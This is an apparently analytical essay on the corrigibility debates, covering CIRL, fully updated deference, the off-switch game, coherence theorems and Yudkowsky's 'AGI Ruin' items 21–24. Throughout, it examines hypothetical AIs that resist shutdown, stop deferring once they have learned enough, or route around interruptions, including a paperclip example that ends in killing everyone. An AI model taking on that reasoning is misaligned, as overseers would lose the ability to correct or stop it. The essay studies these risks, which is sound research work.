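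Yudkowsky then went further, saying that updating an uncertain utility function is coherent and doesn't lead to circular trades or bad bets, so "of course" it is inherently contrary to corrigibility. This assumes that coherence and corrigibility conflict, which is what Shah doubted. The argument from the wrong prior doesn't depend on that assumption.

### What is corrigibility for?

Soares tried to clarify the discussion by restating the purpose of corrigibility, which is to let people survive a failed first attempt. If a CIRL agent has no bugs and its prior really does lead it to goodness, you can just run it.

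For Shah, the point was instead that you don't have to specify the outcomes you want, only a process by which the AI can find them out. He recalled that researchers at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) used to distinguish between MIRI's corrigibility and Paul Christiano's, and said he had fallen out of this good habit. Yudkowsky replied that he had never intended "corrigibility" to mean what Shah described. He thought, based on a post Shah had linked, that Christiano used the word much as he did.

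The next morning, Shah wrote down the two senses he had had in mind:

- In the sense he associated with MIRI, you take an AI that has a goal and modify the goal from outside so that, for example, the AI lets you shut it down.
- In the sense he associated with Christiano, you build an AI that behaves well in certain ways, such as learning what its user prefers and accepting corrections.

He now thought everyone had always meant the second. He suggested that people agreed on the behaviours but wanted them for different reasons. Yudkowsky wanted to survive failures, and others perhaps wanted the AI to keep getting closer to what is good, which Shah called "dialing in on goodness".

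Soares said the second sense sounded a little closer to his own, but he wasn't confident that they understood each other. To check, he listed three reasons a weak young AI might accept a correction: it is corrigible, it is pursuing what is good, or it is pursuing something else and is trying to avoid being shut down.

Soares said that one way to tell that CIRL isn't corrigible is that it doesn't accept corrections when it is "old and strong". A young CIRL agent can accept a correction simply because it learns something from it. If it has the right prior, it is pursuing what is good, but with the wrong prior it may end up accepting corrections only to avoid a shutdown. Only a corrigible AI would go on accepting corrections once it was strong, and by then it may be too late to do anything about one that doesn't.

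He also described an intuitive idea that he thought people would recognise, in which you ask someone to help with a messy and fragile project that you don't fully understand yourself. A helper who understood the idea wouldn't scan your brain and then disregard your objections, because they might have inferred your preferences wrongly. They would even let you operate on their brain when they thought you were making a big mistake. Shah found this idea slippery and vague, though clearly related to corrigibility. He was more confident of the three reasons and the test of the strong AI. He added, as an admitted nitpick, that a young AI might also accept corrections because some of its behaviour was still mindless routine.

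Yudkowsky didn't find Shah's distinction between purposes very useful. His example was a check that detects when activity inside an AI leaves the range it had in training. The check doesn't tell the AI what is good, but it might keep us alive while we work on that, so it could serve either purpose. He has a point about individual techniques, but the distinction matters for a whole design. CIRL was meant to help an AI find out what we want, so it is unfair to judge it as a way to survive a wrong prior.

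The disagreement over the word "corrigibility" continued in a later comment thread between Shah and Simon Skade, who posts as Towards_Keeperhood. Shah still thought Yudkowsky and Christiano meant quite different things by it, and wrote "MIRI!corrigibility" and "Paul!corrigibility" to keep them apart. Skade thought Christiano's idea was much closer to Yudkowsky's than to CIRL, but admitted he didn't really know what Christiano meant.

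They also disagreed about what CIRL shows. Shah said an AI can plan effectively and still accept many kinds of correction in the short run, which should cast some doubt on the claim that corrigibility is anti-natural. Skade answered that the AI would stop accepting correction once it was about as clever as a very clever human. He thought a central hope behind corrigibility was that the AI would still accept correction even if something changed its goal for the worse. But a CIRL agent whose goal goes wrong no longer wants you to fix it.

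Shah replied that an AI can be cleverer than humans without knowing everything. Parents are much more capable than a small child, but if the child cries, they stop doing whatever was accidentally hurting it. Skade pointed out that the parents have only learned a new fact, and that parents often overrule a child when they think they know better. Shah's example shows that an AI could keep listening longer than Skade expected. But the crying doesn't change what the parents ultimately want, and MIRI was worried about corrections that would change what an AI ultimately wants. Shah found it quite plausible that accepting shutdown is especially anti-natural, and said that most CIRL agents wouldn't reliably accept it even at an early stage.

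### Asking questions in StarCraft

On 7 November, Ngo asked how CIRL gets an AI closer to what is good than reward modelling does. In reward modelling, an AI learns to predict human ratings and another process trains it to score well on them. Shah answered that a CIRL agent that is still unsure what humans want chooses relevant questions to ask, avoids irreversible actions, and does things that are good on any plausible view while it waits to learn more. Reward modelling doesn't produce this behaviour by default.

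Ngo then asked why anyone would call what CIRL learns "goodness". He argued that aliens who were given the algorithm, but didn't know what its designers wanted, might say that it extrapolates the unintended consequences of people's behaviour. Shah replied that this depends on how the designers link people's behaviour to what they want. He thought that some fairly simple link would lead to goodness, or close enough to avoid a catastrophe, but he didn't claim that anyone knew what that link was.

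In response, Ngo replaced "goodness" with "winningness" and described AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the strategy game StarCraft, in the same terms. It sends out scouts to learn more about how to win, plays conservatively while it is unsure, and makes moves that are useful either way. Ngo said that the difference between AlphaStar's uncertainty about facts and a CIRL agent's uncertainty about values is only one of wording, because you can describe a CIRL agent as having a fixed goal and being uncertain about some fact to do with humans.

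For instance, "make whichever of paperclips or staples this person prefers" is a definite goal. The AI doesn't know which to make, just as AlphaStar may not know where the enemy base is. Once it finds out, it has no more reason to let the person change its goal than AlphaStar has to let its opponent win.

Shah agreed that the two descriptions are equivalent, and said he had proved it in a paper. But he didn't think this affected his claim, which was only that an expected utility maximiser can behave in these ways. For that, he needed some CIRL agent to exist that does so and ends up pursuing something good, but he didn't need to know how to write its code. Ngo's comparison is still useful because it shows that any good planner that lacks information would be expected to ask questions and act cautiously. This behaviour isn't evidence that the planner will defer to you when it has the information.

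### What they settled

By the end of their exchange, Shah had agreed with Yudkowsky that CIRL doesn't help you survive failures. Yudkowsky had agreed that maximising expected utility doesn't rule out having a prior over utility functions and updating it on evidence. He said he had described the idea in 2001, under the name "external reference semantics", and would have noticed then if there were any simple conflict. Ngo said he thought they all agreed on this point.

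Soares thought CIRL amounted to telling an AI to work out what we "really" want, in some correct sense, instead of trying to spell it out. He considered this part of solving alignment as a whole. He said it irritated MIRI when people presented it as a reason to stop worrying about corrigibility, which he saw as a separate problem. He also strongly advised against trying anything so ambitious with the first AGIs.

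The remaining question was how to give a powerful AI the intended target at all. Shah thought MIRI would call this the target loading problem. You can't train an AI directly on what people would want on reflection, because nobody can compute that to use as a training signal. Even if you could, the AI might learn to pursue something else that happened to agree with it during training, and then behave differently when building nanomachines. Soares called this summary "passable", though not exhaustive.

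Shah later wrote that he had been wrong about why MIRI was pessimistic. He had thought MIRI rejected AIs that learn what is good because such AIs were incompatible with expected utility theory. He now understood that MIRI expected these AIs to fail for the same reason as most other proposals, which was that nobody had a plausible way to instill a chosen target in an AI, even when the target was a process for learning what to do.

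### Blue paperclips, red paperclips

The main difficulty with relying on uncertainty is what MIRI calls the problem of fully updated deference. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes telling an AI to let you shut it down on the grounds that you know something about its ideal target that it doesn't, and can pursue that target better without it. But the AI usually has an even better option than shutting down, which is to learn the target by observing you.

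The blogger Scott Alexander tried to explain this in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022). In an "assistance game", CHAI's term for its approach, an AI tries to maximise a human's utility function, which it has to infer. Alexander imagined an AI that thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, and considers the three equally likely. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer screams and lunges for the off switch.

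The AI now has two theories left. If it makes only red paperclips or only yellow staples, it has an even chance of being right. If it makes half of each, it is certain to get half the possible value. It can also let the programmer switch it off, after which people will pursue what they want without it. Suppose satisfying the true theory completely is worth 100 and people would achieve 60 of that alone. Guessing is worth 50 on average, as is making half of each, so the AI prefers to be switched off. With a million theories instead of two, guessing would be worth almost nothing, and even very incompetent humans would do better.

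But the AI can also refuse to be switched off, find out which theory is true, and then act on it. This is worth 100 minus whatever is lost in finding out. Unless that loss is more than 40, the AI prefers this option to being shut down. In Alexander's version, the AI has a goal that is only slightly right, to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It asks what the colour is, hears that it is red, kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

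Stuart Russell, who founded CHAI and co-wrote both of the 2016 papers, sent Alexander several objections, and Yudkowsky answered them. Alexander had written that nobody knows how to build an assistance game into modern AI. Russell replied that this applies at most to systems based purely on deep learning, and that programs such as AlphaZero, DeepMind's player of chess and Go, still contain old-fashioned search. Yudkowsky said "fair enough", but thought we could give such systems clear goals only in terms of what their sensors detect or in environments their programmers fully understand. He thought nobody knew how to give one a goal about actual paperclips in the world beyond its webcam.

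Russell also objected to the idea that learning human values just moves the problem up a level. He argued that writing down a correct algorithm for the square root of a trillion-digit number is real progress toward finding it. Yudkowsky accepted that a rule for learning what people want is almost certainly much simpler than a full description of it. But he said this helps with building an AI that never needs to be stopped, which is a different problem from building one that lets people stop it. If the rule is wrong, he argued, the AI will still extract all the information it can from people and then do the wrong thing.

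Finally, Russell argued that the AI would still let people switch it off. Continuing to observe is also an action, and people might object to it, for example because the AI is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. By the reasoning of the off-switch game, the AI should announce its plan and let people decide, unless it is already certain what they will say. Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops exploring when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain. He argued that the AI can foresee that point and will protect itself now so that it can act later.

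Russell's argument works if the human's choices are a good guide to the goal the AI is actually pursuing, which the off-switch theorem assumes. If the AI has learned the wrong goal, a person who presses the switch for good reasons may look irrational to it. In the earlier example, an AI that believes people make the wrong choice about the switch 40% of the time stops deferring once it is more than 60% sure its plan is right.

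According to Astral Codex Ten, the crux is whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of what humans want that nobody can correct. Russell thought this could happen only if its designers gave the truth a prior probability of zero, as in a prior that allows only paperclips in three colours. He added that if the AI's goal ended up 0.1% different, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible value, probably far more than they could achieve by themselves. Yudkowsky expected any rule anyone could state today to end up so far from human values that maximising the result would destroy everything of value.

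Russell is right that a small loss of value would be acceptable. But he measures the error by how much value people lose, and a small mistake in the rule can cause a large loss. A rule whose only mistake is counting a convincing simulation of a happy person as a happy person might lose nearly all the value. Still, the paperclip story isn't enough to support Yudkowsky's confidence that every available rule would fail this badly, since Alexander chose an outrageous goal to make the logic clear.

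More recent work still relies on uncertainty. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a human signals a preference, and the AI uses a machine-learning model to estimate how much the human values each outcome. The paper proves that the AI never disables its switch if the human is fully rational. If the human isn't, the AI leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then it might not. The paper therefore advises against building AIs with models that ignore uncertainty, and leaves open whether designers could choose priors that favour deferring to people. It also leaves games with more than one round to future work. Fully updated deference arises in those longer games, because the AI needs time to learn from people before it stops listening to them.

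## Is "consequentialism" precise enough to support the prediction?

Most of the proposals so far accept Yudkowsky's picture of an effective planner and look for a goal, or a false belief, that would make such a planner safe. Ngo doubted the picture. At the end of their session on 8 September 2021, he told Yudkowsky that his claims about consequentialism were off in much the same way as his older claims about recursive self-improvement, because both "defer too much to one very high-level abstraction". Yudkowsky answered that this could be what it feels like to not understand an abstraction.

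### The argument with Hanson

Recursive self-improvement means that an AI gets better at improving itself, and so improves faster and faster. Yudkowsky relied heavily on the idea in his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how quickly AI could advance. In the following decade, AI advanced a long way without recursive self-improvement, mostly because companies trained neural networks with far more computing power. When Ngo and Yudkowsky met again on 14 September, Ngo said that even powerful abstractions get messy in the real world, which tends to make them less applicable.

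Yudkowsky thought he had made a different mistake. He compared it to that of a start-up that worries about serving a million users and then fails because it can't hire enough programmers to build the app. Its worry may have been right, but a more boring problem came first. He still expected a sufficiently smart AI to improve itself very fast, and said he had never claimed that this was how AI would reach human level.

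Ngo replied that the argument about consequentialism must then also assume that nothing else will come along and make the abstraction much less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed. Ngo added that another surprising revolution in AI would make this assumption harder to believe, even if nobody could predict what the revolution would be. Yudkowsky thought such a revolution quite possible, but saw no reason to expect one that would help in exactly the right place. He compared this to expecting to win the lottery because the first ball matched your ticket. He put the chance that a "miracle" of this kind would save us below 10%, largely because we seemed so unprepared to make use of one.

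The history supports Ngo on timing. Yudkowsky could be right about very strong planners and still be wrong about which AIs will matter first. But the history gives no reason to think that very strong planners will be corrigible.

### What has the theory predicted?

Ngo asked for successful predictions that people had made with expected utility theory. Yudkowsky offered the Apollo programme as evidence, since evolution had trained humans to run around the savannah but they also went to the Moon. Ngo said he was asking for predictions, not for evidence in general.

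Yudkowsky replied that utility theory rarely predicts anything new, because people have already noticed the obvious things it predicts. He compared it to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that humans will enjoy sex. He thought no other theory of the mind specifically predicts this, even though it can be dismissed as common sense. In the same way, utility theory predicts that people want some things more than others, think some events more likely than others, and combine the two when they choose. It also predicts that people will look for a way around a regulation that stops them from making money, which is an everyday version of the worry that an AI will look for a way around its off switch.

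Ngo objected that any theory can explain what we already know. Yudkowsky said this was true only if someone derives the predictions incorrectly. Ngo pointed out that they were disputing whether Yudkowsky had derived his own predictions correctly. Anyone can calculate an orbit from Newton's equations and check it against Newton's result, but Yudkowsky had no similarly precise statement of consequentialism from which someone else could derive that a powerful AI will resist correction.

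Earlier that day, Ngo had brought up the human instinct not to kill, which people don't think of as a means to anything. Yudkowsky said this showed how poorly humans understand their own consequentialist structure, and wasn't a departure from it. But if an aversion to killing can be part of a consequentialist mind, perhaps an aversion to disabling off switches can be too. Yudkowsky did not think the instinct was one of the simple patterns that generalise widely, and cited from memory a figure that 40% of deaths among Yanomami men come from fights within the tribe. That may be a good reason to distrust such instincts, but then the argument depends on which habits generalise, which the word "consequentialism" doesn't specify.

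Yudkowsky did make one advance prediction. He said that a large neural network trained until it solves many novel problems will, by default, give weights to outcomes and to the possible paths towards them, and roughly multiply these weights to divide limited resources between conflicting plans. Researchers could test this, but the prediction doesn't specify what the AI gives weight to. An AI that cared a great deal about letting people stop it would confirm the prediction just as well as one that didn't care at all.

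He also said he was less confident about this than about thermodynamics, where he would simply say that you can't build a perpetual motion machine, and there would be no debate. He compared his position to being lost in a forest without a map, where he would still try to work out which way was north but would be wrong to walk as confidently as if he had the map. On 8 September, however, he had compared people who look for ways around consequentialism to inventors who respond to each refutation with a more complicated perpetual motion machine. That comparison suggests a certainty that he disclaimed six days later.

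Near the end of the session, Yudkowsky complained that people apply this standard selectively. Ngo had mentioned Christiano's essay on takeoff speeds, which argues for more gradual progress in AI, and Yudkowsky wanted to know whether Ngo had asked what detailed predictions its theories had made. The complaint is fair, and Ngo's optimism about a long period of useful AI before dangerous AI needs evidence too. But being unsure whether an abstraction applies requires less evidence than being confident that it does.

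### Neptune, calculus and George Soros

The argument continued in the comments after MIRI published the log, and Shah and Yudkowsky's discussion opens with excerpts from those comments. Yudkowsky wrote that Ngo was treating probability theory and Newtonian gravity as the same kind of idea. Newton's theory describes how the world works, and astronomers used it to predict that Neptune existed. Probability theory is a way of reasoning validly, so it is odd to ask which planet people have discovered with it. In the September session, Ngo had offered the central limit theorem as an example of a new prediction from probability theory. Yudkowsky had replied that by that standard he could claim every optimisation algorithm that uses expected utility, which seemed to him too easy a way to win.

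Yudkowsky compared Ngo's request to asking Newton to prove that calculus is a powerful piece of mathematics. He thought a better question for Newton would be how he knows that the planets move as his particular equations describe. In Yudkowsky's view, the corresponding question for consequentialism is how we know that a real AI will end up close to the abstraction.

Ngo answered that he first needed to know whether the abstraction made sense. He compared himself to someone listening to the investor George Soros, whose theory of reflexivity holds that people's beliefs about a market change the market. If Soros said the theory predicted some event, Ngo couldn't check whether it did. He was in much the same position when Yudkowsky told him what consequentialism predicted. This kind of confusion can hardly arise with calculus, because it is so clear how the mathematics applies to mechanics. The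 best remedy would be a full explanation of the concept. Yudkowsky found that very difficult to give, so Ngo had asked instead for impressive advance predictions, which he didn't think Soros could supply.

In another comment, Ngo compared being asked how expected utility theory is wrong about AI to being asked how fluid dynamics is wrong about the economy, where money flows and markets can be turbulent. He called the comparison exaggerated, because he did think there was something very important about consequentialism.

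To meet Ngo's standard, someone would have to define consequentialism well enough for other people to use it, then predict something about AI that they didn't already expect. For example, they might predict that as models get better at planning, training them to accept correction will increasingly reduce their ability on tasks where nobody interferes. Testing could confirm or refute this prediction. Yudkowsky's standard would require evidence that a particular AI resembles the mathematical ideal. Researchers might check whether it trades off time, money and risk at consistent rates across unrelated tasks, and whether it treats being shut down as another risk to reduce. The second check matters more, because an AI could make consistent trade-offs without treating its makers as an obstacle.

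One commenter tried to give Ngo the advance prediction he wanted, using bacteria as the example. A bacterium can often turn one chemical into another and back again, using energy each time. Running both reactions at once would waste energy, like the circular trades of apples and oranges, so you would expect the cell to suppress one of them. Utility theory extends this to whole networks of reactions. At any moment, it should be possible to assign each chemical a value such that the cell suppresses every reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. The commenter hadn't seen any experimental results on this, so it counted as an advance prediction.

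There would be exceptions, because cells sometimes burn energy to be able to respond quickly. Another reader worried that such exceptions made the theory impossible to refute. The commenter replied that if biologists investigated an exception and found no hidden benefit, that would count very heavily against the theory. Ngo called the prediction very useful and thought collecting more like it was one of the most promising ways to bridge the gap between Yudkowsky and his critics. The example shows that coherence can yield testable predictions outside economics. But a bacterium is coherent about chemicals because evolution selected against waste, and the example doesn't show whether training would select against an AI deferring to people.

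Another reader said that critics of a deep theory should point to a specific way AI differs from it instead of relying on general remarks about evidence. Ngo thought this misplaced the burden of proof. By the same reasoning, he said, you would have to accept deep theories linking AI to capitalism, symbolic logic or ethics until you had refuted each one.

Shah had less trouble with the concept. In his summary of the debate, consequentialist planning means forecasting what might happen, considering obstacles and searching for routes around them. He was in "violent agreement" that such reasoning is a major danger and that high-impact plans require it. So the word is clear enough for someone other than Yudkowsky to use, at least to describe how a plan is made. Shah's definition doesn't cover the plan's goal, though, and he thought there was a reasonable chance that the AI's goals would be good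 enough to avoid a catastrophe.

### What coherence theorems prove

Yudkowsky told Ngo that a dozen mathematical "spotlights" all point to expected utility. The best known is the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. It concerns an agent choosing between gambles with known probabilities, and assumes four things about the agent's preferences:

- Completeness: given any two options, it prefers one or is indifferent between them.
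- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when each is one part of an otherwise identical gamble.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

The theorem is that an agent meets these conditions if and only if you can give each outcome a number such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher average.

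Suppose an AI can finish a project, half finish it or abandon it, and we assign 1 to finishing and 0 to abandoning. By continuity, the AI finds half finishing exactly as good as some gamble between finishing and abandoning. If that gamble has a 70% chance of finishing, half finishing gets the number 0.7. Suppose the AI is then offered an even chance of half finishing or abandoning. By independence, we can replace half finishing with the equally good gamble, so the offer is worth a 35% chance of finishing. The AI will therefore prefer a 40% chance of finishing to this offer.

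That is all the theorem proves. To conclude that an AI will resist correction, you also need to argue that capable AIs will meet the four conditions, that an AI that meets them will pursue results in the world, and that being corrected interferes with achieving those results. Thornley, whose design for a shutdownable agent depends on dropping completeness, regards the first claim as the one that coherence arguments are supposed to establish.

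In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley argued that they don't answer it. AI safety researchers had often claimed that theorems show an agent is liable to pursue a dominated strategy unless you can represent it as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is always at least as good and sometimes better. Thornley found no such theorem. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem describes agents that meet its conditions, but doesn't show that agents that violate them will lose anything.

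This matters most for completeness. Suppose again that you can't rank a week in Rome against a week in the mountains, whether or not Rome includes breakfast. You hold a ticket for Rome with breakfast, swap it for the mountains, and then swap that for Rome without breakfast. You don't object to either swap, but you end up with something worse than you started with. Thornley answers that you can avoid this by following a simple rule of never choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down. You would then refuse the second swap and lose nothing, even though you still couldn't rank Rome against the mountains.

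Some readers objected to the title of *There are no coherence theorems*, because by Yudkowsky's own definition a coherence theorem only has to show that if you avoid shooting yourself in the foot in some sense, you can be viewed as coherent in some sense. One commenter said that Thornley would need a more compelling case against completeness, and against other ways of showing that an incoherent agent can be made to lose. The objection about the definition is reasonable, but it defends the name more than the argument, since someone still has to show that leaving two holidays unranked is a way of shooting yourself in the foot. A better reply is that if you follow Thornley's rule, your choices on this trip are the same as those of someone who ranks the mountains above Rome, so an observer could describe them with a utility function. But you might have kept the ticket for Rome instead, and no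 ranking would have made you do so. That freedom is useful for an AI with a shutdown button, because it lets the AI have no preference about when it shuts down and still waste nothing.

### The robot that only twitches

Shah had attacked a different part of the argument in a 2018 LessWrong post, "Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior". A robot that does nothing but twitch maximises expected utility perfectly if its utility function assigns 1 to every history of the universe in which it twitches exactly as it does, and 0 to every other history. You can construct such a function for any behaviour, including letting people switch you off. So even if every capable AI maximises some utility function, it doesn't follow that it pursues results in the world, let alone that it resists correction.

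This works because the utility function can depend on everything that happens. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell consider an agent whose actions have certain results and whose values concern only the state of the world at the end. Suppose it can walk between three rooms but always stays in the one where it starts. Staying in the first room is optimal only if that room is at least as good as the other two, and the same is true of the second and third. So its behaviour is optimal only if all three rooms are equally good, in which case any behaviour would be optimal. Coherence therefore does rule out some behaviour once you fix what the agent's values can depend on.

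An agent that lets people send it to any room looks just as indifferent, which is close to what Turner proved about accepting every correction. The theorem supports Yudkowsky's case if powerful AIs care mainly about how things end up. It doesn't help show that they do, because it assumes what the agent's values are about, which is what Byrnes and Yudkowsky disagreed on.

Katja Grace defended a weaker conclusion in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), which reconstructed the argument Shah had attacked and argued against his rejection of it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) accepts that advanced AIs needn't be coherent or goal-directed, but says that those that start out at least slightly goal-directed will face some pressure to become more coherent, and arguably more goal-directed. An AI that cares a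 little about getting things done has a reason to stop undoing its own work, whereas the twitching robot has nothing to gain from changing.

This seems the most defensible use of the theorems, and it fits what Yudkowsky told Ngo about training gradually removing self-defeating habits. But the pressure may be weak, and it acts against what is wasteful by the AI's own standards. If the AI wants people to be able to stop it, stopping when they ask isn't wasteful. Something else, such as a fault in how training gives AIs their goals, would have to explain why it doesn't want people to have that ability.

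### The forecasts of September 2021

Yudkowsky suspected that "Stack More Layers" alone, making networks like GPT-3 ever larger, would not lead to a GPT-6 that was a true AGI. He expected a dangerous system to have a dial that people could turn up, as they can make DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero search more deeply. By late 2026 there is a GPT-6, and the descendants of GPT-3 have come much further than his remarks about memorised shallow patterns would suggest. But besides adding layers, developers trained the models by reinforcement on difficult problems, and users can now have them think for longer, which works somewhat like a dial. His forecast was only about adding layers, so this progress probably doesn't refute it. The claim about corrigibility didn't depend on the forecast, because that claim was about strong planners however people build them.

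He also thought it would plausibly be much easier to build a superhuman theorem-prover that wasn't agentic, though he allowed that he might be wrong. AI has since settled some famous open problems in mathematics, but mostly through general-purpose models that also write software and find security flaws, not the narrow provers he had in mind. This fits his comparison with red and blue cars, since skill at mathematics has arrived together with other skills. It doesn't show that a narrow prover was impossible. Nor does it test corrigibility, because he had made an exception for mathematics and an AI can have both kinds of skill and still accept correction.

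The third forecast was that less than five years would pass between roughly human-level AGI and AI that would destroy the world if someone turned it up. If that period began in 2025, the forecast has until 2030 to come true. Soares took Yudkowsky to be confident that there wouldn't be a long stage of "half-capable" systems between shallow pattern-matchers and laser-like planners, while Shah expected the shallow heuristics to deepen gradually. The years since 2021 look more like what Shah expected. Yudkowsky had said he would have no right to complain if such a stage occurred, and in November he withdrew his flat statement that AGI would kill everyone before companies commercialised self-driving cars. Corrigibility could be just as anti-natural after a long half-capable stage, but people would have more time to study the problem on AIs that can't yet kill them. Yudkowsky's own test for a powerful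 AI was whether it could put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate, and nobody has built one that can.

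## Why did "AGI Ruin" say trained corrigibility would break in new situations?

More years with half-capable AIs help only if what people learn about correcting a weak AI remains true of a strong one, and Yudkowsky thought it wouldn't. On 6 November 2021 he told Shah that he expected "the optimization to generalize and the corrigibility to fail", and in June 2022 he based several items of "AGI Ruin" on the same prediction. The prediction is about training, so it could come true even if somebody had a good design for an off switch in theory.

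### From emails to nanomachines

Shah and Yudkowsky discussed a hypothetical AI that has learned by playing every video game, predicting text and images, and doing simple tasks with robots. Its developers then train it to behave well on the internet. They show it a tweet or an email, it writes a reply, and a user rates whether the reply is good. The AI isn't yet clever enough to fool these users or do much harm. Later, the developers want it to design nanomachines for a pivotal act.

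Yudkowsky didn't think developers could train an AI on the dangerous task itself. They couldn't have it build a billion nanosystems and label the lethal ones as bad, because the first lethal one would kill everyone who could do the labelling. Even if they survived, they might have no good examples to reward, or be unable to tell the good ones from the bad. So the AI would have to learn corrigibility on safe tasks and keep it on dangerous ones.

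What an AI has learned can carry over to unfamiliar tasks. Yudkowsky himself said that humans generalise "from the savannah to the vacuum", and Shah reminded him of his own argument about red and blue cars. So Yudkowsky had to explain why skill would carry over but corrigibility wouldn't. Part of his answer was that the AI's thinking would change, so whatever training had done to keep its old thoughts corrigible would have to work on thoughts of a different kind.

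Soares gave a fuller reason the next day. He said that patterns of thought useful for many tasks are latent in the problems an AI faces, and training repeatedly reinforces them. The values people want it to have are not latent in those problems, and training is much further removed from them. For example, an AI that learns to plan ahead in a game can use the same skill to write software, but neither task teaches it whether to let somebody switch it off.

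This explains well why planning would carry over. It is a weaker reason to expect corrigibility to fail, because a property that the AI doesn't learn from the problems might still survive by luck.

### Items 21 to 24

In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky tried to show that luck wouldn't be enough. Written out as premises, items 21 to 24 run roughly as follows:

1. When an AI has false beliefs or reasons badly, its predictions fail, and training corrects it.
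2. When an AI has the wrong goal but behaves well in training, nothing corrects the goal.
3. Effective thinking has a fairly simple core, which is why skills learned on some problems work on others. Alignment has no such core.
4. With almost any goal, an AI that thinks effectively has a reason to avoid being shut down.
5. So if people train an AI to accept shutdown on safe tasks, the training will very probably fail once the AI's abilities reach far beyond those tasks.

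Item 21's contrast between beliefs and goals is the best part of the argument. Suppose an AI multiplies two-digit numbers correctly unless one of them ends in 7. It will get about 190 of 1,000 random problems wrong, and training will soon remove the fault. Now suppose an AI lets people stop it only when it thinks somebody would notice a refusal. If somebody would notice in all 1,000 of its training cases, it scores the same as an AI that always lets people stop it, so the scores don't favour either one.

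Developers could add training cases in which the AI believes that nobody is watching. That would help if they thought of the right cases and the AI believed they were real. Yudkowsky doubted this would work, arguing in item 14 of "AGI Ruin" that an AI may not seriously consider overpowering its makers until it really expects to succeed. He expected training against toy versions of that choice to produce patches that break later.

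After training, too, an AI with a false belief will be surprised by what happens in an unfamiliar field and can correct itself, but an AI with the wrong goal gets no such surprise. People could tell it about the mistake, but that helps only if it is still corrigible.

Item 22 adds that alignment has no simple core, or at least none that training would find more easily than evolution could have found a way to make humans want genetic fitness. Yudkowsky offers the human case as evidence for this claim, but mostly he asserts it. On their own, items 21 and 22 would support something like Shah's view that trained corrigibility might or might not survive.

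In item 23, Yudkowsky argues that pursuing almost any goal actively works against corrigibility, because "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". He also cites MIRI's failure to find a formula for an agent that accepts shutdown without seeking it. In *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, MIRI similarly argues that an AI would resist having its goal changed, and compares this to offering you a pill that would make you enjoy committing murder. You would refuse the pill, even though you would be happy afterwards, because you would judge it by the values you have now.

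The coffee argument is correct for an AI that wants only to bring the coffee. An AI that wants to bring it unless somebody says stop loses nothing by stopping when told to, although it may still try to keep people from telling it. Yudkowsky also warns in item 23 that many lines of reasoning against corrigibility may appear only at high levels of intelligence. If he is right, good behaviour in weaker AIs is little evidence of how smarter ones will behave, but his claim is also hard to test before AIs become that intelligent.

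### Two ways to build a safe AI

In item 24, Yudkowsky distinguishes two approaches and says people confuse themselves by switching between them. One is to build an AI that wants exactly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer, a target he calls coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Such an AI wouldn't need to be corrigible. The other is to build a corrigible AI that doesn't want exactly what we want.

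Yudkowsky thinks that two approaches to alignment fail, for different reasons. The first is CEV, which aims to build an AI that wants what we want, and he thinks it is too strange and complicated to teach on the first try. The second is corrigibility, which aims to build an AI that lets people switch it off. He says this is somewhat more workable but runs against behaviour that comes with general intelligence. People can confuse the two approaches by using each to dismiss worries about the other. Someone who worries that the AI might have the wrong goal can reassure themselves that people will switch it off, and if they then worry that it won't let them, they can tell themselves that it will want what we want.

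The two approaches can help each other more than he acknowledges. An AI whose goals are nearly right loses little, by its own standards, when people correct it, so even a weak tendency to accept correction might be enough. But this depends on what "nearly right" means, because an AI that could use whole galaxies might see a small change to its goal as an enormous loss.

Yudkowsky's wording is also blunter here than in the logs. On 6 November, Shah's summary said that we should expect a catastrophe "unless we find a way to constrain the goals" of an AI's plans. Yudkowsky objected that he didn't go around "randomly slicing away huge sections of the solution space", and suggested saying that we should expect one "by default". The phrase "by default" doesn't appear in items 21 to 24. In September 2021 he had called corrigibility "moderately strongly contrary" to powerful planning, but in item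 23 he simply calls it "anti-natural to consequentialist reasoning". Item 21 ends with what reads like a general law, that capabilities generalise further than alignment.

Yudkowsky hadn't changed his mind about what is possible. "AGI Ruin" says in its introduction that human science could solve all of the difficulties with 100 years and unlimited retries. But the introduction also invites readers who know the basics to skip ahead to the technical items, and those who do will miss this qualification.

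### A false sum or a new topic?

Item 24 also has a new version of the 2 + 2 = 5 comparison. Yudkowsky imagines a system that has practised arithmetic until it has grasped the common principles, and developers who want it to say, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555. He says they might manage this for the problems in training, but it is "incredibly likely to break" on new problems far from those. He adds that the developers are not asking for an opinion on something that the core of the system's thinking "was previously neutral on".

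The false sum is fragile because the system can get the right answer in many other ways. It can add 222 and 221 to get 443, then add one more to get 444. If 222 + 222 really were 555, then taking 222 away from 555 should leave 222, but it leaves 333. The better the system gets at arithmetic, the more of these ways it finds.

Corrigibility would be a learned exception in an AI that wants only to bring the coffee but lets people stop it. The AI's predictions, its search for obstacles and its desire to bring the coffee would all lead it to conclude that it should prevent interruptions, and only the exception would lead it to allow them. As the AI became smarter, it would find more ways around the exception, such as talking people out of interrupting or arranging for another machine to finish the job.

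But corrigibility could instead be like the choice of which sum to do next, which arithmetic leaves open. Nothing in arithmetic requires anyone to finish adding 222 and 222, and a calculator doesn't make a mistake when somebody presses the clear button. If the AI fundamentally wants to do a job in a way that leaves people able to stop it, it has no separate desire for coffee that would give it a reason to argue against the exception. It would use its planning ability to leave people in control, just as another AI would use its own to make paperclips.

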